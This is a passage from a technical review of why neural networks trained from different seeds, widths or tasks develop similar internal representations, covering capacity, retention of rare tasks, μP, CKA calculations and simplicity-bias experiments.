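| Coverage | Rises mainly for networks of different designs or sizes | Where the function class first contains a near-optimal solution | The complexity of the tasks |
| Optimization | Rises while seeds still end at different losses | Where all seeds reach the same low loss | Longer training or a better optimizer |
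| Averaging | Rises smoothly, including before training | Near 1 for same-task pairs, possibly lower for disjoint pairs | Less variation between units |
| Retention | Rises in steps as networks learn further tasks | Where the network has learned the rarest task | The frequencies of the tasks |

If simplicity bias strengthens with model size, that would also help explain a rise in similarity. Some of the rise may also be an artefact of measurement. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) report that trends with scale in whole-kernel similarity largely disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and the choice of layers.

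### Which features a narrow network keeps

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of network, width determines which tasks the network learns. They consider $K$ regression tasks, where task $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples. Each task's targets depend on certain directions of the input, called its features. Feature $j$ of task $k$ has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, and the features of different tasks are perpendicular. A shared encoder compresses each input to $N$ numbers, and a separate linear decoder for each task predicts the targets from them.

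A feature that the encoder leaves out adds its full strength to the task's error. With the best possible decoders, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_N(U) = \mathrm{tr}(M) - \mathrm{tr}(U^{\mathsf T} M U), \qquad M = \sum_{k} \pi_k C_k,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the $N$ perpendicular directions that the encoder keeps, and $C_k$ is the matrix whose eigenvectors are the features of task $k$ and whose eigenvalues are their strengths. The first term is fixed, so the lowest loss comes from making the second as large as possible. The best choice is the $N$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. Because the tasks have no features in common, these eigenvalues are simply

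$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

which Huang and colleagues call utilities. A network of width $N$ that minimizes the loss therefore keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility and drops the rest.

For example, suppose task A supplies 85 per cent of the examples and task B 15 per cent, and each has three features, with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The utilities are then 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for A, and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for B. At width 2, the best network learns A's two strongest features and none of B's, although a network of the same width trained on B alone could learn B's two strongest. B's first feature appears at width 3.

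The most precise test of the theorem uses 32 tasks with one feature each, all equally strong, so that utility depends only on frequency. Task $k$ has a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$, so the most common task makes up about 62 per cent of the examples and the rarest about 0.06 per cent. A network of width $N$ should learn only tasks 1 to $N$, so task $k$ should first be learned at about width $k$. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64, and counted a task as learned if the encoder captured more than half of its feature. Tasks were first learned at almost exactly the predicted widths, with small deviations because the researchers had not tried every width.

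In this setting, more training doesn't make up for a lack of width. In a version with several features per task, Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps at six widths between 8 and 256. The error on tasks that a network had no room for still stayed near that of a constant guess.

A network needs room for a rare task and must also learn it from very few examples. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of narrow networks to interference. Common tasks change the encoder only through their remaining errors. In a wide network these errors soon shrink, so the updates weaken and barely change the rare task's features. In a narrow network the errors stay large, and the updates erase what the network learned from the last rare example. To test this, they withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping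 its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text, and mixed in two invented tasks at controlled rates. Both tasks assign a secret number from 0 to 99 to each of 100 arbitrary tokens. One task is to decide whether the first of two tokens has the smaller number, and the other is to add two tokens' numbers modulo 100.

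Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. When the comparison task appeared at moderate frequencies, models of all sizes that had reached the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task, though larger models got there faster. When there was only about one example per batch, this relationship stopped holding for the smaller models one after another, and their loss on the task stopped falling. Easier optimization would produce the pattern at moderate frequencies, and retention would produce the one at low frequency.

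### When more width means more tasks

Huang and colleagues did not measure how similar their trained networks were to one another, so the effect of retention on similarity has to be inferred. The idealized case of random boundaries in a plane suggests how large it could be. Suppose every network trains on ten tasks, but narrow networks learn only two while wide ones learn all ten. Widening then raises the average CKA between networks that share no tasks from about 0.70 to about 0.91. An experimenter who checked only which tasks were in the training data would attribute this increase to size, although the number of tasks learned also rose.

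When two seeds train on the same tasks, retention need not make them more alike at all. This is easy to work out for the networks with 32 one-feature tasks, if the encoder's directions are perpendicular and of equal length and the inputs vary equally in every direction. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the projections onto the directions that encoders A and B keep, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_A P_B)}{\sqrt{N_A N_B}}.$$

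With unequal frequencies, two seeds of the same width that both minimize the loss keep and drop the same tasks, so their CKA is 1 at every width up to 32, including width 1. Networks of different widths are less similar. CKA with a network of width 32 is 0.5 for a network of width 8 and 0.71 for one of width 16. Retention therefore most clearly predicts that similarity to a wide reference network rises with width.

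An encoder of width 32 can already learn everything the tasks require. The extra directions in a wider encoder may stay random if nothing in training shrinks them. In that case, CKA between networks trained from two seeds falls to about 0.52 at width 64, because two random sets of directions barely overlap in the experiment's 1,024-dimensional input space. Capacity beyond what the tasks require can therefore make networks less alike, unless something else determines how they use it.

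Making all the tasks equally frequent is a natural control for retention because it removes rarity as a reason for dropping a task, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks the network can represent. In the same model with equal frequencies, any $N$ perpendicular directions within the space of the 32 tasks are equally good, so different seeds can learn different ones. If the choice is random, the CKA between seeds averages $N/32$. It would rise from 0.25 at width 8 to 1 at width 32, a steeper increase than with unequal frequencies. Equal frequencies are therefore a useful control only when the network is wide enough to represent every task.

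A more reliable control is to measure similarity only among networks that have learned every task, as judged by a threshold chosen in advance. If similarity still rises with width, the number of tasks learned can't be the reason. The comparison should start at a width where nearly all seeds meet the threshold, since the few that meet it at a very small width may be unusual.

### Widening a network and nothing else

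Park's city tasks would suit a width experiment because small transformers can learn them. An experimenter could keep the six layers and vary the hidden size from, say, 64 to 1,024, with several seeds at each width. All the networks would train on the same rows of text, with the same number of updates and the same loss function. The measurements should cover pairs of networks trained on the same task, pairs with no tasks in common, pairs of different widths, and untrained networks.

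Wide networks usually reach a lower loss than narrow ones in the same number of updates, so it may be impossible to match both updates and loss. The solution is to compare the networks twice, once after equal numbers of updates and once at checkpoints with equal loss. If wide networks are more similar to each other than narrow ones are after equal updates, but not at equal loss, faster learning is enough to explain the difference.

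Changing a network's width usually changes how far its features move during training, even when the tasks, data and number of updates stay the same. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs from the layer below. Under the standard parameterization, the initial weights are random, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The $n$ contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is about the same size at every width.

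By contrast, an update from Adam, a widely used optimizer, changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ early in training. The signs of these changes either all match those of the incoming activations or are all opposite to them, so their effects on the weighted sum of $n$ inputs add up instead of cancelling. The sum therefore shifts by an amount proportional to $\eta n$. At a fixed learning rate, a single update moves the features of a layer with 1,024 units about eight times as far as those of a layer with 128.

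Under the standard parameterization, plain gradient descent needs a smaller learning rate as the network gets wider to keep training stable. At that rate, the features of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values. Two such networks would have similar kernels because each kernel averages over many random features, even though neither network had learned much in its hidden layers. Similarity could therefore rise with width because the hidden layers learn less, rather than because wider networks find better solutions.

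Maximal-update parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, is meant to remove this confounder. It sets the initial weights and learning rates layer by layer so that features change by about the same amount during training at every width. With Adam, the hidden layers' learning rate is proportional to $1/n$, which keeps $\eta n$ constant. The output weights start at a typical size of $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the features change together and their combined effect on the output would otherwise grow with width.

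Some evidence suggests that μP makes training more comparable across model sizes. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) cite a result by Noci and colleagues (2024) that some properties of the loss surface's curvature stay largely stable across sizes under μP. μP does not remove the effects of coverage, averaging or retention. But if similarity rises with width under the standard parameterization and not under μP, the rise is probably due to how far the features moved during training.

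The OLMo experiments lack this control. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for every model, while the hidden size varied from 64 to 4,096, so the larger models' features may also have moved further with each update. The models also differed in depth, since the smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16. Small models might have retained more of the rare tasks with a learning rate chosen for their width. This objection is weaker for the staircase, because the theorem predicts the width at which each task appears.

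### What wider networks have in common

The finding that wider networks learn more similar representations predates the Platonic hypothesis. In 2018, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio reported that wide image classifiers trained from different seeds had more similar representations than narrow ones, using a score based on canonical correlation. Kornblith and colleagues, whom Huh and colleagues cite, found the same in 2019 on CIFAR-10 with CKA. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, similarity rose with width both between seeds of the same width and between each network and the widest one, and it levelled off sooner in the early layers. Both studies predate μP, so neither separates the effect of width from that of the amount of feature learning.

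In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues studied networks whose features still change during training as the networks are made wider. Early in training, wide networks of different widths had nearly the same loss curves and made nearly the same predictions on individual inputs. On an easy image task, this agreement lasted throughout training, but on ImageNet and language modelling the differences grew during training.

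Vyas and colleagues also separated two sources of difference between widths. One was variance between seeds, which fell in proportion to $1/N$, as averaging predicts. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removed this variance, but the ensemble still did worse than one wide network. The other source was therefore error that narrow networks share, which averaging over more seeds can't remove. Averaging explains only part of the effect of width on outputs.

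### Many seeds at several sizes

Testing these mechanisms in language models requires several expensive training runs at each size. The largest public collection of such runs, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same collection of text and the same number of updates. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and how the text was shuffled and packed into batches, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two makes models differ.

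The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement reached about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 updates, then fell to about 0.5 by 10,000 and stayed there. van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations remain similar across seeds because simple classifiers could extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech, about equally well from each seed. Their geometric measure compares successive checkpoints of the same run rather than different seeds. Two networks can contain the same information and still have different kernels, so the classifier results don't show how kernel similarity changes with size.

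Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the seeds at each size. They measured the differences by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For about the first 16 updates, all the models gave nearly uniform probabilities. The models then became much more alike until about update 256, as they learned how common each token was. Between updates 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply because they began to use context in different ways. They then slowly converged again, with the larger models converging faster. The smallest models stopped converging and ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

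This is good evidence that size matters for agreement between outputs, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The models also differ in depth, since the three smallest have 6 layers, the 160-million-parameter model has 12 and the 410-million-parameter model has 24. Models can also produce similar outputs from different representations.

One outlier seed probably makes the effect of size look smaller than it is. van der Wal and colleagues found that seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had unusual accuracy and spikes in their loss. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of the ten possible pairs at the largest size include seed 3. Leaving out seed 3 would be a simple way to check this.

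Results for rare tokens may help to identify why larger models converge. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models ended training less alike on rare tokens than they began, but agreed much better on frequent ones. If larger models converge because they retain more of what is rare, size should increase convergence most on rare tokens. There is less reason to expect this if the cause is averaging. An initial test could use the same runs to compare the effect of size on rare and frequent tokens at equal overall loss.

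*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) offers less favourable evidence for size. It compares how attention to the previous token develops during training in Pythia models trained from different seeds. Models of different sizes were more alike when both were larger, but seeds of the same size varied more as size increased. A ratio comparing the separation between sizes with the spread within one size fell from 11.4 at 14 million parameters to 3.37 at 70 million and 2.42 at 160 million.

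Coverage is consistent with this result, because it mainly explains why networks of different sizes would converge. Averaging predicts that networks of the same size trained from different seeds should become more alike, and they did not. But the comparison covers only the development of a single attention pattern, and whole kernels could behave differently.

### A task of known complexity

Nobody knows the width at which coverage should stop mattering for a language model. Matveev and colleagues avoid this problem by using one network, the teacher, to generate the task for another, the student. The teacher has ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs. The student has the same design but between 3 and 20 hidden units, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. A student with at least ten hidden units can do this exactly, so the complexity of the task is known in advance.

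Matveev and colleagues then measured how many directions in weight space the trained student's performance depends on. They identified the directions along which small changes affect the outputs most, and rebuilt the student's weights from those directions alone, starting with the most important. They call the number of directions needed to restore a given level of performance the behavioural recovery rank. Each additional hidden unit adds 21 weights and biases. It raised the rank by an average of 10.8 when the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 when the student was wider. This difference was clear when they required moderate accuracy, but not when they required a very close match.

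The bend that coverage predicts appears in the predicted place, but in a measure of a single network's complexity. Matveev and colleagues did not compare different students' representations, and their five seeds would not allow a fair comparison because each seed also has a different teacher. They trained every width for 4,000 steps at the same learning rate, and they acknowledge that separating capacity from width-dependent optimization needs further tests.

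Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, suggest that a network's performance can level off before its internal complexity does, so accuracy is an unreliable way to find the bend. As width rose from 32 to 160, test accuracy increased only from 95.3 to 96.9 per cent, and it was almost flat from width 64. Yet the number of directions needed to reach a given accuracy kept growing roughly in proportion to width. There was only one run per width.

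With a small change, the teacher-student design could test convergence. The experimenter would fix one teacher, train several students at each width from 3 to a few hundred, and measure CKA between the students' hidden layers. If the curve of CKA against width bent at 10 and the bend stayed there with longer training, that would support coverage. If the bend came later and moved toward 10 with more training, optimization would be the better explanation, because a student with exactly ten hidden units has none to spare if one gets stuck. A smooth rise that continued well beyond width 10 would suggest averaging, because a wide student can use several units to copy one of the teacher's, and the numbers of copies even out only gradually as width grows. If making some of the teacher's outputs rarer in training moved the bend, that would support retention.

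The same design can provide disjoint tasks. Two teachers could have the same ten hidden units but different output weights, and each student would learn from only one teacher. All the tasks would then depend on the same ten features, but students of different teachers would have no outputs in common. If widening the students made those with the same teacher more similar, but not those with different teachers, greater size would have made training more repeatable without making networks with different tasks converge.

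## The case for simplicity bias, and tests that change regularization at fixed behaviour

A network with more capacity than its tasks require has more equally good solutions, and different seeds may reach different ones. If large networks still end up alike, something in training must favour some of these solutions over others.

According to the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis, networks' representations converge because training is biased toward simple fits. This bias can come from implicit regularization or from an explicit penalty such as weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has a similar effect because it penalizes heavy reliance on any one unit. Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with citations and a diagram rather than an experiment, so experimental evidence has to come from other work.

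The case for simplicity bias also depends on what "simple" means. One measure is the weight norm, the sum of the squared weights. Another is the rank of a representation, the number of independent directions it uses; its effective rank is roughly the number that carry most of the variation. A third is description length, the number of instructions needed to reproduce the patterns in the data. In *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes the Platonic hypothesis, Huh (2024) takes description length as the ideal and uses effective rank as the practical measure. Which of two networks is simpler can depend on the measure, and preferring simplicity by some of these measures would not make networks alike.

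### The same outputs with almost any kernel

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a representation can vary when the outputs stay the same. They studied two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$ with hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. These networks can learn only linear functions, but they have many equivalent solutions, all of which Braun and colleagues could write down.

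Most of the freedom comes from one operation. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The product $W_2W_1$ doesn't change, so every output stays the same, but the kernel changes from $X^{\mathsf T}W_1^{\mathsf T}W_1X$ to

$$X^{\mathsf T}W_1^{\mathsf T}\,(Q^{\mathsf T}Q)\,W_1X,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. A rotation leaves the kernel alone because $Q^{\mathsf T}Q$ is then the identity. Any stretching changes it.

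Suppose the task is to copy ten uncorrelated, equally variable numbers from input to output. Network A triples the first five numbers in its hidden layer and divides the other five by three, and its second layer reverses this. Network B does the same with the two groups swapped. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, yet the CKA between their hidden layers is only about 0.02.

A preference for low rank cannot bring A and B together, since both already use the minimum of ten directions. A preference for low effective rank would be worse, because it would favour A and B, which are almost as different as they can be, over a network that passes on all the numbers unchanged. Effective rank is about 5 in both A and B, but 10 in that network. A preference for low weight norm would favour the network that passes on the numbers unchanged, since its squared weights add up to 20, compared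 with about 91 for A or B.

Braun and colleagues took a network that learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy, and chose weights that make the items' hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. The outputs are still correct, but the kernel no longer reflects the hierarchy. Inputs that are irrelevant to the task allow the hidden representations to vary further, because the hidden layer can represent these inputs as long as the readout cancels their effect.

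This is a problem for task breadth as a complete explanation. Adding tasks to a linear network may force its hidden layer to carry more directions, but $Q$ remains free however many tasks there are. Breadth can determine what information the layer must contain, but in this model it can't determine the kernel by itself.

### Penalties that make the kernel unique

Braun and colleagues prove that minimizing either the weight norm or the representation norm among the solutions determines the kernel. They define the representation norm as the sum of the squared hidden activations over all the training inputs plus the squared readout weights. In both cases, the hidden layer is unique up to a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the kernel.

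The two kernels usually differ. In the simplest case, each input feature $j$ is uncorrelated with the others, has standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and affects a separate output with strength $s_j$. The variance that feature $j$ contributes to the hidden layer is then

$$s_j\sigma_j^2 \;\text{ at minimum weight norm}, \qquad s_j\sigma_j \;\text{ at minimum representation norm},$$

apart from an overall scale. The kernels are guaranteed to coincide if the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If one of the ten numbers in the copying task has a standard deviation of 3 and the others have 1, the variable one gets nine times the variance of each other number under the first rule but only three times under the second. CKA between the two solutions is about 0.89, although they still produce identical outputs.

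Training can get close to the minimum-weight solution without any penalty. When gradient steps are very small, the difference $W_2^{\mathsf T}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}$ keeps its initial value throughout training. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) use this familiar result to explain why representations can depend on their starting weights. If both layers start near zero, they end up almost balanced, and the balanced solution has the smallest weight norm. If they start with large weights, the imbalance persists and differs between seeds.

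Robustness to noise could also select a solution, depending on where the noise enters. Braun and colleagues show that noise in the inputs increases the expected error by an amount that depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Performance on new data also depends only on this product. Neither can distinguish between networks that compute the same function, so neither constrains the kernel. Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight matters more when the hidden activations are large, and an error in an input weight matters more when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

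$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of training inputs and $c$ does not depend on which solution the network uses. Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the representation norm. Networks that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights therefore have the same kernel if they learn the same data.

To check whether similar freedom exists in nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST. They then optimized its hidden activations until those for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted labels the same across the training set. The output scores may still have changed. In a stricter test, they used transformations that leave the outputs exactly unchanged, such as adding units with no outgoing connections, or duplicating a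 unit and halving the outgoing weights. These also produced a kernel that no longer reflected the task.

Braun and colleagues applied the exact transformations to networks from eight random initializations. With almost no noise, none of the transformations increased test error. Input noise increased it only when they had changed weights in input directions that never varied in training. Noise in the weights increased error faster in networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units, although duplication did less harm because some of the noise averaged out. The linear results therefore carry over qualitatively. But they constructed the unusual networks deliberately, so the experiment shows that such solutions exist but doesn't show how often training finds them.

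Efficiency may not lead to the same solution in other architectures. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied a network that receives a number and has to reproduce it after a delay. Minimizing the weights gives a rank-1 solution that holds the number in one persistent pattern. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds roughly the same solution. Minimizing activity instead favours many recurrent directions, which pass a weak signal along and amplify it just before the output is due, but this makes the network more sensitive to noise. So whether efficiency makes networks converge may depend on whether weights or activity are minimized. The difference could also be hard to detect in a kernel, because in the activity-efficient networks the directions that most affected the output carried little of the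 variance.

### A proof of perfect convergence

Ziyin and Chuang prove that two linear networks can reach a CKA of exactly 1 for every pair of hidden layers, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive differently transformed inputs. The theorem first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025). Each network has any number of trainable linear layers between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger architecture. To model two views of the same data simply, one network receives $Z_Ax$ and the other $Z_Bx$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are invertible. Both learn the same labels, which include random noise.

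The proof relies on an approximation of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. To first order, SGD with learning rate $\eta$ behaves as if it were minimizing

$$\mathbb E[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb E\|\nabla \ell\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\nabla\ell$ its gradient with respect to the weights. When $\eta$ is small, the extra term chooses among the solutions that already have the lowest loss. The label noise is essential, because without it every gradient would be zero at every perfect solution and the term could not distinguish between them.

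The argument then uses the same freedom as $Q$. Multiplying one layer by a matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged but makes one layer's gradients larger and the other's smaller. The total size of the gradients is smallest when the two layers' gradients balance. This balance and the requirement that the network fit the data together determine the hidden representation up to rotation and scale. The result does not depend on the fixed matrices or on $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, so both networks must have the same kernel.

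Ziyin and Chuang attribute convergence to symmetry rather than to any of the three causes proposed by Huh and colleagues, but their explanation is closer to simplicity bias than this suggests. For a two-layer network with equal noise in every output, the extra term is a weighted sum of the squared activations and the squared readout weights. Minimizing it gives the same kernel as minimizing the representation norm, which is a measure of simplicity. Symmetry explains why there are many equivalent solutions, but training reaches a particular one because of an implicit bias toward small gradients.

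The ten-number example also shows why transforming the inputs doesn't matter at minimum representation norm. Suppose a second network receives the most variable number divided by three but must still output the original. For that number, $\sigma_j$ is 1 instead of 3, and $s_j$ is 3 instead of 1. The product $s_j\sigma_j$ is unchanged, so the two networks have identical kernels. At minimum weight norm, $s_j\sigma_j^2$ falls from 9 to 3, and the CKA between the networks is about 0.89.

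The perfect agreement breaks down under several conditions:

- **Weight decay.** It balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients, so the hidden layers depend on how each network's inputs were transformed. This does not contradict Braun and colleagues, whose uniqueness result is for networks with the same inputs.
- **Infinitely small steps.** Without the extra gradient term, the representation retains traces of the initial weights.
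- **Transformed labels.** Tripling one output for one of the networks changes which solution has the smallest gradients. In the ten-number example with equal noise, tripling the most variable number's output lowers CKA to about 0.78.
- **Incomplete training.** A network can stop at a saddle point, where it has learned only the strongest parts of the task.
- **Different information.** Each network may receive features that the other lacks, and the labels may depend on them.
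- **Instability.** SGD cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply for its learning rate, and the solution that gives perfect agreement can be very sharp.

The condition on labels matters most for the Platonic hypothesis. The theorem allows different inputs but requires the same labels. Networks with disjoint tasks have different labels, so the theorem can't explain why Park's city networks became more alike when they shared no task. It also leaves out much of the comparison between vision and language models, which differ in what they learn to predict as well as in their inputs.

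Ziyin and colleagues tested the theorem on pairs of six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed MNIST images. They report that the representations became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers, in both linear and tanh networks. The tanh result goes beyond the theorem, but the task was small and both networks learned the same labels.

### The same picture from two kinds of search

Researchers rarely find two nonlinear networks with the same outputs but very different training histories. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found some on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's output for every input. Users chose pictures they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced variations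 by changing the networks' weights and gradually adding units and connections.

One line of breeding produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes the same thing, then used SGD to train a copy of that architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look the same, but the hidden units differ greatly. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and there are only 24 distinct patterns of activation. The SGD network has many more patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network often produces a meaningful variation, such as a wider mouth, whereas in the SGD network it distorts the picture.

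Kumar and colleagues found similar differences for two other pictures, and for networks with only ReLU units. To check whether a rotation was hiding the SGD network's structure, they also looked at its activations along their main directions of variation, and the network still appeared disorganized. This supports the view that a network's outputs don't determine its representations. It also counts against the idea that SGD finds the simplest solution by every measure, because the evolved skull network seems to need a shorter description, whatever the sizes of the weights.

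We can't tell from the comparison which difference between the searches was responsible. Evolution started with small networks, people chose which pictures to keep, and symmetry appeared long before the skull did. SGD had a fixed architecture and a single target from the start. Kumar and colleagues cite 2011 work by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The networks it evolved were larger than the originals, so the open-ended search may matter more than the algorithm.

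Most of the evidence consists of pictures of hidden units and the effects of changing weights. To connect it with convergence, an experimenter could train ten SGD networks on the skull from different seeds and compare their kernels with one another and with the evolved network's. The SGD networks might be disorganized in ten different ways or in much the same way. If they were disorganized in much the same way, SGD would have a strong bias that makes networks converge on a representation that is not simple, in the sense of having a short description.

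### What simplicity bias predicts

If a bias in training makes representations converge, changing the regularizer should change representational similarity even when the networks' outputs stay the same. The task-breadth and capacity explanations don't predict this, because the tasks and the function class haven't changed. Networks trained with the same regularizer should also have more similar representations than networks trained with different ones. In the ten-number example, CKA is 1 between two networks at minimum weight norm, 1 between two at minimum representation norm, and 0.89 between one of each.

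Braun and colleagues observed this pattern in simulations. They moved linear networks at random through the set of solutions, with or without one of the norm constraints. Without a constraint, the similarity between kernels fluctuated unpredictably. It stayed constant between networks with the same norm constraint, and was constant but lower between networks with different ones. They imposed these constraints directly, so someone still needs to test whether ordinary training has the same effect.

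Weakening the simplicity bias should reduce any similarity that the tasks and width don't produce on their own. The encoder with twice the width that its 32 tasks required had a CKA of about 0.52 between seeds, and a penalty that shrank the random spare directions should bring this close to 1. In very wide networks, removing the penalty may have little effect because averaging over many random units already makes the kernels similar, so a test should include moderate widths.

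Simplicity bias should increase convergence less when networks have disjoint tasks, since different tasks usually have different minimum-norm solutions. In the idealized case of random boundaries in a plane, the average CKA for two tasks per network is about 0.81 if the hidden layer has the smallest weight norm that lets a linear readout produce the signed distances, compared with 0.70 if the layer holds the distances themselves. Simplicity bias can therefore strengthen the effect of breadth. With one task per network, the average is 0.5 in both cases, because the bias can't add a direction that the task doesn't use.

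Training networks on differently transformed inputs would help to distinguish the bias due to weight decay from the bias due to gradient noise. If weight decay dominates, networks trained on the same inputs should agree better than networks trained on differently transformed ones. More weight decay could then make networks with the same inputs more similar and those with different inputs less similar. The transformation should make little difference if gradient noise dominates.

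### Matching outputs instead of accuracy

A regularizer often changes what a network computes as well as how it computes it. If strong weight decay makes all the networks give less extreme probabilities, their representations might become similar for that reason. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two classifiers that are each 97 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 6 per cent of images, and they can assign very different probabilities where they agree on the label.

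Matching networks' outputs requires comparing all their output scores, both on the inputs used to measure similarity and on new ones. One way to match them is the teacher-student design, in which students from different seeds learn to reproduce one teacher's scores on a large set of inputs. Half the students are trained with one regularizer and half with the other. Outputs should differ no more between students with different regularizers than between students with the same one. If the representations still group by regularizer, the regularizer is a much better explanation than a difference in behaviour.

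If a strong penalty prevents students from matching the teacher, the experimenter can first train them without it, then minimize it while holding their outputs fixed. Braun and colleagues made their elephants in a similar way, using an optimizer that put more weight on preserving the labels until they stayed the same. A test of this kind should hold the full scores fixed, not just the labels. Measuring similarity before and after the second stage would then show how the penalty affects it when the networks' functions don't change.

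A bias may make representations more alike partly by making networks compute more similar functions, and matching networks on behaviour removes that part of the effect. Researchers should therefore report similarity both with and without matching.

### Ways to change the bias, and what else they change

No practical intervention changes the bias and nothing else.

| Intervention | Effect on the bias | What else it can change |
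|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Favours small, balanced weights | Fit to the data; effective learning rate in networks with normalization |
| Dropout | Penalizes reliance on individual units | Noise during training; speed of learning; strength of the penalty at different widths |
| Initialization scale | Small weights favour low-norm solutions; large ones preserve more of the random start | Training time; the risk of stopping at a saddle point |
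| Learning rate and batch size | Larger steps and smaller batches strengthen the preference for small gradients | Stability; number of updates or amount of data processed |
| Optimizer | Changes which of the equivalent solutions training reaches | Speed; how far features move; the effect of weight decay |
| Activation function | Changes which functions are easy to express | The function class, and so capacity |
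| Sampling without gradient descent | Removes the optimizer's preference | Competence, if few samples fit; the sampling method adds its own preference |

In the many modern networks that normalize the activations in each layer, weight decay acts partly as an increase in the learning rate. Shrinking the weights before a normalization step leaves the outputs almost unchanged but makes each later update larger relative to the weights. The experimenter can check for this effect by recording the relative size of the updates and adjusting the learning rate to keep it constant.

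Weight decay and gradient noise can also work against each other. For deep ReLU networks, Ziyin and colleagues derive the condition

$$\eta\left(\mathbb E\|g_i\|^2 - \mathbb E\|g_j\|^2\right) = 4\gamma\left(\|W_i\|^2 - \|W_j\|^2\right),$$

where $g_i$ and $W_i$ are the gradient and weights of layer $i$, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, the layers' gradients have to balance. As the learning rate approaches zero, their weights have to balance instead. An experiment that varies the learning rate at fixed weight decay therefore changes the mixture of the two biases.

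Doubling the batch size and the learning rate together provides a control. Near a solution, the variance of the gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the implicit preference depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling both should leave that preference about the same as long as the steps are small. If similarity changes anyway, the cause is probably something else, such as the number of updates. Adam complicates this test because it gives each weight its own effective learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues note that this breaks even the rotational symmetry that ordinary SGD preserves.

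Changing the activation function is the least informative intervention for this purpose. Replacing tanh with ReLU changes which functions the network can compute, so any effect on similarity could be due to capacity. Matching outputs on a finite set of inputs would reduce this problem but not remove it.

For a very small network, an experimenter can avoid the optimizer by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that reproduce the required outputs. The similarity among these networks shows how much agreement the tasks and architecture produce under that sampling distribution. Comparing them with SGD-trained networks with matching outputs shows what the optimizer adds. But drawing weights from a normal distribution already favours small ones, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with wider and narrower distributions. For larger networks, almost no draw will fit. A random walk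 through the solution set, like the one Braun and colleagues used, is more practical, provided it runs long enough that its results no longer depend on the trained network it started from.

### Whether the bias grows with size

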